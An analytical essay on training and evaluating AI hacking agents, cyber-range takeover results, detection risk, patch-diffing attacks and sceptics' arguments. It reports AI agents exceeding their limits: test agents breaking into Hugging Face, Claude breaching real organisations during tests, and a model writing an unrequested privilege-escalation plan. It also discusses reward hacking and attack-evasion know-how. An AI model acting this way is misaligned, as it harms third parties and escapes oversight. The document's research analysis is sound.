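A year later, a larger project used a stricter check than a captured flag. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned published vulnerabilities into training tasks, accepting an input only if it crashed the vulnerable version of a program and did not crash the repaired one. They trained the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on successful runs by another model, GLM 5.2, which had general instructions for analysing vulnerabilities. The resulting model, OpenAegis, solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks within an hour each, up from 29.6% before this training.

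OpenAegis also beat its teacher, which solved 43.3% without the instructions. A model trained by imitation usually copies its teacher's mistakes as well as its skill, but here the verifier had discarded the failed runs. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because OSS-Fuzz was a source of both the training tasks and CyberGym's tasks.

Suitable tasks are scarce, and *CyberForge* (2026) calls the supply of training data the binding constraint. Its system plants new flaws in existing programs and runs the modified programs to confirm that each flaw works, so developers don't have to wait for people to find and publish real vulnerabilities.

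Checks that accept false answers are especially harmful when a model is trained on the runs they accept. If only 34% of those runs are true successes, about two thirds of what the model learns to imitate is failure. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises a related concern about CTF-Dojo, which accepts a run when the agent obtains the flag, without anyone examining how the agent did so.

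### Training without running anything

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another experiment by the same group, used no live environments. It contradicts the results described so far, which suggest that this kind of training needs a working environment. One language model played the hacker and typed commands, while a second played the computer and invented plausible output. The second model had a person's published solution, including the flag, and could give hints when the first got stuck. The researchers kept runs that ended with the correct flag and passed checks on format and on agreement with the published solution.

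After training on 9,464 of these imaginary sessions, Qwen3-32B solved 33.4% of the same 323 challenges on real systems. That is about five more challenges than with CTF-Dojo, a difference too small to mean much. CTF-Dojo needed about a twentieth as many runs. Real execution may explain CTF-Dojo's efficiency, but the two experiments also used different training challenges and partly different teachers.

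Cyber-Zero shows that a model can learn useful hacking skills without executing anything during training. The training data still depends on earlier execution, because it draws on reports by people who attacked real programs and confirmed their solutions by capturing real flags. The method works only where such reports exist, so it offers no obvious way to learn from a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

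Zhuo and colleagues saw smaller gains on the professional challenges and suspected that unverified runs capture difficult reasoning poorly. But the 32-billion-parameter model trained on CTF-Dojo's real runs solved 7 of those 40 challenges, the same number as their model. In this small sample, training on real runs made no visible difference on the hardest problems.

### Turning the check into a reward

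Reinforcement learning uses the verdict more directly and learns from failures too. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a captured flag and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts capture the flag, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The size of the difference determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt.

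If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. By the formula for repeated attempts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing a success when *p* = 0.01, and about a 0.2% chance when *p* = 0.0001. Training with a verifier therefore works only on tasks the model already sometimes solves.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model stopped pursuing hard challenges because the reward for a correct flag came too rarely. The researchers restricted training to easy challenges. They also gave half a point for code that ran without an error. That reward is easier to earn, but it may teach a model to write harmless programs that solve nothing.

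Graded rewards are another remedy. *Mastermind* (2026) gives credit for intermediate milestones in reproducing a vulnerability, much as ExploitBench scores the steps towards an exploit. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains a model to gain full control of a Linux machine. The model first imitates a teacher, then practises with confirmed administrator access as its main reward. Imitation alone does not prepare it for situations caused by its own mistakes, which the teacher never encountered.

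Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using sanitizer reports to help train a large general-purpose model. The model must trigger a particular known flaw in an OSS-Fuzz project, and it earns the reward only if the sanitizer reports the right kind of fault in the right function. Xiaomi rejected the before-and-after comparison that Yang and colleagues used, because that comparison can wrongly fail a correct input when the repair is incomplete. It also rejected language-model judges, whose verdicts on the same input varied from run to run.

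Security made up only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, and most of the rest were programming. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the whole stage cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That model scored 94.0% on CyberGym, compared with 40.0% for its predecessor. Xiaomi had corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark with the same method it used for training, so the score isn't comparable with other developers' results.

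### Does the skill carry over?

Xiaomi's security tasks rewarded the model for triggering flaws, not for exploiting them. Exploitation scores still rose between the two generations of the model, from 16.6% to 47.9% on ExploitBench and from 0.2% to 17.8% on ExploitGym. But the new model also received extensive training in programming and other agent work, so the gains are not strong evidence that learning to trigger flaws transfers to exploiting them.

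The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 95.1% on CyberGym, slightly better than Pro, but only 6.0% on ExploitGym, about a third of Pro's score. Similar scores on the rewarded task therefore don't guarantee similar scores on a harder task that builds on it.

Transfer can also fail between two fields that both have good checks. Zhuo and colleagues gave hacking challenges to models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7%, while a general model of the same family and size solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none, apparently because it had become so specialised that it no longer followed the instructions. These were small models with narrow training, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier model trained on many kinds of work at once.

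There is less evidence about tasks without a reliable check. MiMo-V2.6-Pro improved greatly on a benchmark of professional documents, but its training had also included office work and visual design, partly graded by language models. Xiaomi found automatic checking difficult in some fields, including scientific research and long game-development projects. For these, it trained separate teacher models on synthetic demonstrations and had the main model learn from the teachers, rather than relying on transfer from other tasks.

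That choice suggests that practice on checkable tasks was not enough, though some of the benefit may still have carried over. To test this cleanly, researchers could train two copies of one model, only one of them on tasks with automatic rewards, and have experts compare their work on problems that no program can score.

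## From a test machine to a live network

An agent that writes an exploit works on a copy of the target, where no defender sees its attempts and it can start again after each failure. In his argument about industrialised hacking, Sean Heelan considers whether the rest of an attack can be done this way. He distinguishes problems that an agent can solve offline, before it touches the real target, from problems that it must solve in the real environment, where some actions permanently end the search. If defenders notice an intruder, they may shut it out and ruin the whole operation.

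Heelan puts four parts of an intrusion in the second group: breaking in with an exploit, moving from one machine to another, keeping access, and stealing data. He says his QuickJS experiment provides less information about these. He suggests watching site reliability engineering, a legitimate job with the same difficulty. These engineers keep a company's live systems running, and one wrong command can delete its main database. If companies successfully sell agents that do this job with general-purpose models, the same models can probably do more of an intruder's work. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

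### What an intruder can check

Most steps of an intrusion still give some immediate feedback.

| Step | What the intruder learns at once | What the intruder cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit on a copy | Whether it works on the copy | Whether the target has the same build and settings |
| Breaking in | Whether the target obeys a command | Whether the attempt raised an alarm, or the machine is a decoy |
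| Using a stolen password | Whether the system accepts it | Whether the login looks odd to someone reading the logs |
| Moving to another machine | Whether that machine obeys | Whether defenders are following the route |
| Keeping access | Whether the connection works now | Whether defenders have found it and plan to close it |
| Stealing data | Whether files arrive | Whether they are genuine, and whether the transfer attracted attention |

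The middle column contains the same kind of evidence as a captured flag or a working shell. The last column is mostly about what the defenders know. "Nobody has noticed" is a claim about every log, alarm and employee in an organisation, so no single observation can prove it. Losing the connection gives an intruder some reason to think somebody noticed, but keeping it proves little, because defenders sometimes watch an intruder for a while before they act.

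Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that models have improved less at staying hidden than at the steps of an attack that give clear feedback. Astra averaged 100% on network attack simulations, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Those evasion scores had plenty of room to rise, though two models from one developer are a small sample. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

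### When a mistake ends the search

The formula for repeated attempts assumed that a failure costs only computing time. Suppose instead that each action on a live network succeeds with probability *p*, gets the intruder thrown out with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. An intruder who keeps trying succeeds before being thrown out with probability

p / (p + d)

With *p* = 0.01 and no risk of detection, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If *d* is also 0.01, its chance of success falls to 50%, and if *d* is 0.05, it falls to 17%. A larger token budget doesn't change these figures unless the agent uses it to choose better or quieter actions.

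This limit applies to one target. An attacker who would accept any of 20 similar organisations, and has a 17% chance at each, has about a 97% chance of getting into at least one if the attempts are independent. In practice they aren't fully independent, because the first organisation to catch the attacker may warn the rest. Still, Heelan's third condition protects much better against a spy who needs one particular ministry's files than against a criminal who will accept any victim.

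### Thirty-two steps with nobody watching

Researchers test this kind of work on a **cyber range**, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is the larger of the two networks in its experiments with token budgets. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test the initial break-in.

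AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeovers, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
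| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

GPT-5.5's first published score was 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the successful models, but it is less likely to explain the overall progress, because later models kept improving. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result by the time AISI compared open and closed models, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

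AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so we can tell little from its failure about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. An attacker with a private copy of such a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or block its use.

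None of these runs included active defenders or defensive tools, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company, so *d* in the formula was zero. The agents had to carry out a long plan and recover from failed steps, which is harder than writing one exploit, but they didn't have to stay hidden. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

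### A hardened network with no security team

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a much harder range it had spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Unlike "The Last Ones", "Zero Energy" had no planted way through, so nobody knew beforehand whether an attack was possible.

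The network belongs to a fictional company with separate corporate, management and research systems. To win, the agent had to recover the flag, which was a scrambled form of the main research administrator's password.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The "five hours" in some headlines was the fastest single run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault interrupted its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, despite its strong result on "The Last Ones". AISI had expected no public model to solve "Zero Energy" in 2026.

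According to AISI, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Heelan had doubted that current models could do this kind of in-place search, though mistakes here carried less risk than on a live network. The range's machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alarms and shut the intruder out.

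Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and switched off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

The models might do better with a human partner, which AISI didn't test, and AISI expects that larger budgets or better supporting software could also improve the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' technical skill, but it is harder to apply to their chances against a live organisation, because the test left out the people who might have stopped them.

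Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks the newest models could, and perhaps probably can, break into some British organisations unaided. He thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection would help only if they reacted in time.

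### Putting a defender on the network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacks by AI agents on several simulated networks, first with no active defence and then with other AI agents defending them. Attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on the undefended networks and in 0% to 55% on the defended ones.

In a military scenario, a defender based on Claude Opus 4.6 prevented the attacker from taking any of 15 machines. In a business scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%. On one set of small networks, the most effective defensive strategies stopped the attacker from capturing any flags, in some cases for as little as $1.31 per session.

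Good monitoring mattered most, because defenders can't respond to intrusions they don't detect. The AI defenders also made security mistakes that human teams make. The strongest attacker in the study was Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps of "The Last Ones" on average, so the figures may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models would presumably improve the defence too. AISI plans to add active defences to its own ranges.

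### How a patch becomes a test bench

An attacker can avoid much of the risk on a live network by doing more of the search offline. N-days make this easier because, when maintainers fix a flaw in a program that others install on their own machines, an attacker can often obtain both the old version and the new one.

Suppose version 4.2 of an image viewer differs from 4.1 only in having an extra check on the stated size of a picture. The changed lines show where the flaw was. An attacker can also use the two versions to run the before-and-after test that CyberFactory used to select training tasks, by looking for a picture that makes 4.1 break a rule but leaves 4.2 unharmed, and no defender sees the failures.

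Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's explanation of why AI suits searching for n-days. A zero-day search may cover a whole program, but an n-day search can focus on the versions before and after a change and the maintainers' notes about it. ExploitBench gave its models a similar starting point.

The attacker can't learn from the two copies whether a particular website still has the old version. But an attacker who already has a working exploit needs far fewer risky actions. In the earlier formula, increasing *p* from 0.01 to 0.5 while *d* stays at 0.05 raises the chance of success from 17% to 91%. If the site has been patched, the attacker can move on to another.

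### Google's account of exploit_agent

In November 2026 Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating every step from finding a flaw to exploiting it, with no person involved. The case was identified by its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, and Mandiant, its company for responding to break-ins. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The system used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after patches, look for the flaw each patch had fixed, write an exploit and run it.

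Google also found stolen data on the server, along with scripts for use after a break-in. Records of the targets suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. A label in the settings described the system as a pilot.

These finds show that somebody built an automatic attack system and had data from real victims, but not how well the system worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't say how many organisations were affected or who ran the server. Google also didn't establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent was used to steal the data. The operator could have used the server's other tools.

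The role of AI is also partly an inference in Google's next example, an attack on users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers used AI to produce working exploits for two PaperCut flaws within a day. Four days later, an attacker targeted hundreds of organisations. The attacks were observed, but Google said only that the attacker probably used AI. The researchers' exploits make AI a plausible explanation for the speed of the attacks.

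The evidence that criminals and spies use AI agents as tools is firmer. Google saw several groups run free agent software, designed for authorised security tests, during real intrusions. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one such program, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations since at least August. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google also described a password-stealing campaign in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and run the operation, all in under six hours.

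Google says that, for now, these programs "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That makes sense for an attacker who has many possible victims and can tolerate losing access to some of them. It also fits the results on test networks, where agents have become very good at attacking, but their ability to avoid detection is either unmeasured or mediocre.

An easy-to-run verifier improves results only for people who use it, and many people who generate exploits apparently don't check them at all. After the maintainers of PHP, a language for building websites, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

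### What the exploitation counts can show

If AI were making attacks easier, we might expect attackers to use more vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined this in September and concluded that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. The figures below combine those in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026).

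| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Monthly average of exploited zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. If the totals include all the zero-days, subtracting them leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. N-days would then account for roughly 60% of the increase.

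The cause of the rise has not been established. Google's data record which flaws attackers used but seldom how they wrote the exploits, and Google wrote only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI an easier or more efficient way to turn patches into exploits. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, since monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. That increase may also be partly due to AI, because people who look for flaws in order to fix them use it too. Each public patch for an AI-found flaw gives attackers another pair of versions to compare.

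An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. The case doesn't show that the attackers used AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google calls confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

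Attackers used only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Because the numbers are so small, a single campaign or a large batch of disclosures can change a month's total considerably. August had 22 exploited zero-days. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.4 a month instead of 11, not far above the 2025 average of 8.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered two explanations for the small rise in zero-day attacks. AI may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet at finding important new ones, or attackers may be finding many such flaws and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely. The first is hard to reconcile with the serious flaws Claude found in Firefox. Attackers with AI may also have little need for zero-days, because many machines still lack patches for known flaws.

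Google's totals probably miss some of AI's effect. Public vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, and cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a public identifier. The totals also count each exploited flaw once, whether attackers use it against one organisation or, as with PaperCut, hundreds. They would not change if an AI system used the same flaws to break into ten times as many websites.

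## How far cheap checks answer the sceptic

The sceptical argument has three premises: language models can't verify their own plans, other software makes up for this only where a sound verifier or a simulator exists, and dangerous domains have neither. Hacking tests the third premise directly, but it is a much weaker test of the first two.

### Do dangerous domains lack a verifier?

The sceptic's claim covers every dangerous domain, so one exception refutes it. Hacking is clearly dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects attackers to use AI to plant ransomware, steal data and take control of systems in times of hostility. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that on 11 May Google announced the first known case of a major crime group using AI to find an unknown flaw, which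 the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Hacking results can also be checked automatically. A sanitizer can prove that an input breaks a memory rule, and if an exploit fetches a fresh secret from a clean copy of the target, it works on that copy.

Automatic checks cover only part of hacking. No comparable check can confirm that a break-in has gone unnoticed, or find a fault in a shop's unwritten refund rule. A sceptic can therefore still argue that dangerous projects usually include some steps that are hard to check. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a model can't complete a harmful project, because an attacker may be able to skip those steps, get them right by luck or leave them to a person.

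Kambhampati never excluded software from the checkable domains. He noted in 2024 that model-written code is more useful when an interpreter, a program that runs code directly, can pinpoint its syntax errors. A profile in Shaastra, a science magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists coding with planning and arithmetic among the problems that LLM-Modulo's outside verifiers can check. His work is reassuring about dangerous domains only if none of them resembles coding, and much of hacking is coding.

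### Does a model still need outside checks?

The results fit the premise that a language model needs outside checks to be reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made false claims about memory faults even when it had a validation tool, until a separate program withheld every claim that failed validation. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly warns that a model without external tools "won't get you very far" in vulnerability research. Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* reports that an earlier model became useful as soon as it could test its hypotheses on a real system, while the surrounding software checked each claim, for example with a compiler or a crash. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati says today's best systems succeed because ordinary software often guides the model and verifies its output.

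Marcus goes further and counts any call to run code as a use of symbolic AI. By that definition, an agent that tests its target in a debugger is a hybrid, and its success supports the approach he has long recommended. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that such hybrids are the most promising route to robust reasoning. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay from Imperial College London, calls the combination of language models and fuzzing a "poor man's neurosymbolic" method. But Marcus's definition is so broad that almost no useful agent could count as evidence against his approach.

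A prediction from 2024 is better evidence, because it could have turned out wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a model can't improve by training on plans that only it has criticised, but that plans that pass outside critics should make better training data. CTF-Dojo and CyberFactory later trained models on runs that had captured a flag or caused the right crash, and the models improved. Cyber-Zero is a partial exception, since its models improved without running anything, although they learned from solutions that people had already tested.

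The claim that only a verifier helps remains unproven. Experiments in which a verifier helps can't show that nothing else would have helped, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did improve its Blocksworld plans by criticising them itself. A proper test would need a domain without a good verifier, but most of hacking has one.

### Does success at hacking require a world model?

It is harder to say what hacking shows about the model itself. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) describe models such as o1 as better generators of guesses. They attribute the improvement to training on problems with checkable answers, which teaches a model to produce more answers that a verifier would accept. They call this LLM-Modulo at training time and the result "compiling reasoning into retrieval".

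Their own tests show a large gain. Without a worked example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 587 of 600 Blocksworld problems and 317 of 600 in the version with misleading names, compared with one for GPT-4. But when a problem had no solution, the reasoning models confidently produced a plan anyway and gave elaborate, false explanations of why it would work. Putting o1 inside the LLM-Modulo loop improved its accuracy further.

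If models mostly retrieve what they learned in training, they should do best on flaws like those in their training data. GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% on old V8 flaws to 39% on recent ones fits this. So does Mythos Preview's discovery of a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which Anthropic had presented as major. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a review on the security blog flyingpenguin, dismisses the discovery as recall because the code was a University of Michigan implementation that MIT had patched in 2007. This objection bears on whether models reason, but the danger remains because FreeBSD still had the flaw.

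Other results fit the retrieval explanation less well. Astra exploited two previously unknown V8 flaws and got through AISI's "Zero Energy" network, which had no planned route. These results don't rule out retrieval, because Kambhampati uses the term loosely for something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. An agent that combined familiar techniques in a new way would fit that description.

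The text a model writes before its answer doesn't settle the question either. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment in which Kambhampati's lab replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. An agent's log may therefore read like a careful investigation without showing how the agent reached its result. The agent's behaviour can provide some evidence. Netskope's researchers report that Mythos "ran ahead of the loop" in several places and wrote an analysis of how to gain higher privileges that nobody had requested. This suggests foresight, but it is an anecdote from a company that sells security products. A more direct test would be to have a model predict what a program will do with an unfamiliar input before running it.

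Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute responded to this kind of argument by saying that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust a system, including when they can't verify the answer. Bubeck's view is enough for someone writing an exploit on a copy of the target, since the exploit works however the model arrived at it. Mitchell's concern applies on a live network, where a wrong prediction can end the operation.

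### What a sceptic can still claim

Attackers have used AI agents in real intrusions, and models can write working exploits for widely used software, so it is no longer reasonable to claim that language models can't be dangerous at all. Prominent sceptics don't make this claim, though some of their remarks come close.

In late 2025 Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack that it said had needed almost no human oversight. When a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would hurt open models. NewsX reports that in April 2026 he dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview as "BS from self-delusion".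 In these remarks LeCun attacks Anthropic's account and motives, but he doesn't deny that AI can help an attacker.

Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested Mythos with sandboxing turned off, that open models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. After AISI tested the model, he wrote in *Claude Mythos, evaluated* that it was much less frightening than some commentators had claimed but "really does arm attackers to a greater degree" than earlier models.

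A more defensible claim is that language models are dangerous only where someone can check their results. Some of the best evidence for it comes from 2024 work by Benedikt Stroebl with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who often criticise inflated claims about AI. In their programming experiments, some weak models could not match a stronger model's accuracy even with unlimited retries when the check on their answers was unreliable.

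How reassuring this claim is depends on what counts as a check. A fraudster also finds out whether a victim has paid, but more slowly and at greater risk than someone testing an exploit. An attacker can also test an attack in software and cause damage outside it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems are now connected to networks. Most of what a hospital does is hard to simulate, but an attacker who wants to shut one down may only need to test an attack on its software.

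The hacking results bear least on the claim that language models will never become dangerous general agents. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun, speaking at the VivaTech conference, called language models useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. Someone could accept every hacking result and still agree with him. Marcus sees hybrid systems as only a beginning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises one that beat a pure model at planning with far less energy, but notes that its designers built it for a particular purpose. A general system would have to work out for itself what each new task requires.

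### "The verifier did the work"

Fuzzers had used the same sanitizers for years, yet in the AI Cyber Challenge comparison a fuzzer still missed 22 planted flaws that the competing systems found. This counts against the view that the hacking results are mostly due to the sanitizer or test machine. Michał Zalewski said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that "we are seeing a very fundamental shift", although he wrote the fuzzer AFL and had more reason than most to see the new tools as more of the same.

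Others give the credit to the software around the model. flyingpenguin's review reports that a free harness (the software that runs the agent) with two cheaper Claude models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and that two of them matched flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Another team, Calif.io, reproduced the FreeBSD exploit with Claude Opus 4.6 in about four hours. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quotes Schneier as saying, "You don’t need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." Newport also describes a test of eight existing models, all of which found a flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

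Repeating a discovery is easier than making one, because whoever designs the test knows what there is to find. Marcus acknowledges that the open models worked on a simplified version of the task. In Anthropic's Firefox test, where the task stayed the same, the number of working exploits rose from 2 with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. Cheap models may be able to find many of the same flaws, but there is much less evidence that they can exploit them as often.

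If cheap models can do much of this work, Mythos Preview is less special but more people can attack software. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, Schneier says the evidence may not support calling the model a step change and that many smaller models are just as capable. He also expects AI-assisted attacks to make the world much more dangerous, which is consistent with these doubts.

### "This is a tool, not an agent"

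This objection can mean that a person has to guide the model through the work. Anthropic's 2025 report is poor evidence against it, because outsiders could not check how much the attackers had done themselves. One security consultant complained in The Stack that the report gave defenders no technical traces to look for. AISI's network tests are better evidence. In one of them, "Zero Energy", GPT-6 Astra chose its own methods and typically worked for more than 40 hours to get through.

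The objection can also mean that the model has no aims of its own. That is mostly true in these experiments, where people set the goal, and it is also true in the attacks where operators chose the victims. But an agent doesn't need its own aims to do something its operator never intended. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic has examined four incidents in which a configuration error gave Claude real internet access during a hacking test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without such access. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests of this kind. Anthropic has since searched its records of other tests and found no further cases of similar severity.

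These incidents show that a model can break into real systems without anyone directing each step. Claude had false information about where it was, so they aren't evidence that it wanted to attack anyone. They fit LeCun's worry about agents that can't predict the outcome of their actions more closely. A model that misunderstands its surroundings can still do harm if its attacks work.

### "A few checkable steps are not a whole attack"

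Heelan's distinction between offline and live search explains why the rest of an intrusion may be harder to automate than writing the exploit. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that some models seemed able to plan only because they could easily recover from mistakes in their test world. An agent can also recover easily on a test machine that it can reset, as it could on AISI's first networks, which had no active defenders, but not on a network with an alert security team.

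Attackers can avoid some of the live search by working out an n-day exploit offline from a published patch. They may not need to wait for the patch. In September, Schneier (2026) relayed a developer's account of using agents to find an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, early enough to have used it well before a public patch was available. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source projects can't go on keeping flaws secret while they prepare a patch if attackers can work this fast.

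That still leaves moving through the network, staying hidden and stealing data. Heelan thinks it would be odd if models could automate programming and the running of live systems but not this work. His argument is reasonable, though it relies on an analogy. The evidence that models can do these steps is stronger for cases where no defender responds.

Two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Marcus observed in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had released the model after adding some guardrails. This counts against the most extreme predictions, but it is weak evidence about the longer term because two months is short, the public version had safeguards, and attackers often benefit from keeping a successful intrusion secret.

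Much also depends on how quickly defenders can repair their systems. Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, especially where systems are "easy to patch and verify", such as phones and browsers. Older and embedded systems are harder to update, so they think there may be a few years of constant hacks first. Anthropic also expects defenders to benefit most in the long run but warns that attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

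*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* questions whether defenders can win by copying the attackers' method. Each bug report leads to one repair, but the rule that the program broke may remain unwritten. The essay therefore recommends using AI to discover and write down such rules. Attackers need them less, because one working exploit may be enough.

### "Success here predicts success elsewhere"

In *We're Getting the Wrong Message from Mythos*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from the hacking results. He argues that Mythos is good at hacking because it is good at everything, since nobody trained it specifically for security. He says that far fewer than 1% of security experts have ever combined several minor flaws into a serious one, and he expects that if Mythos can do that, it can also handle emails, analysis and reports.

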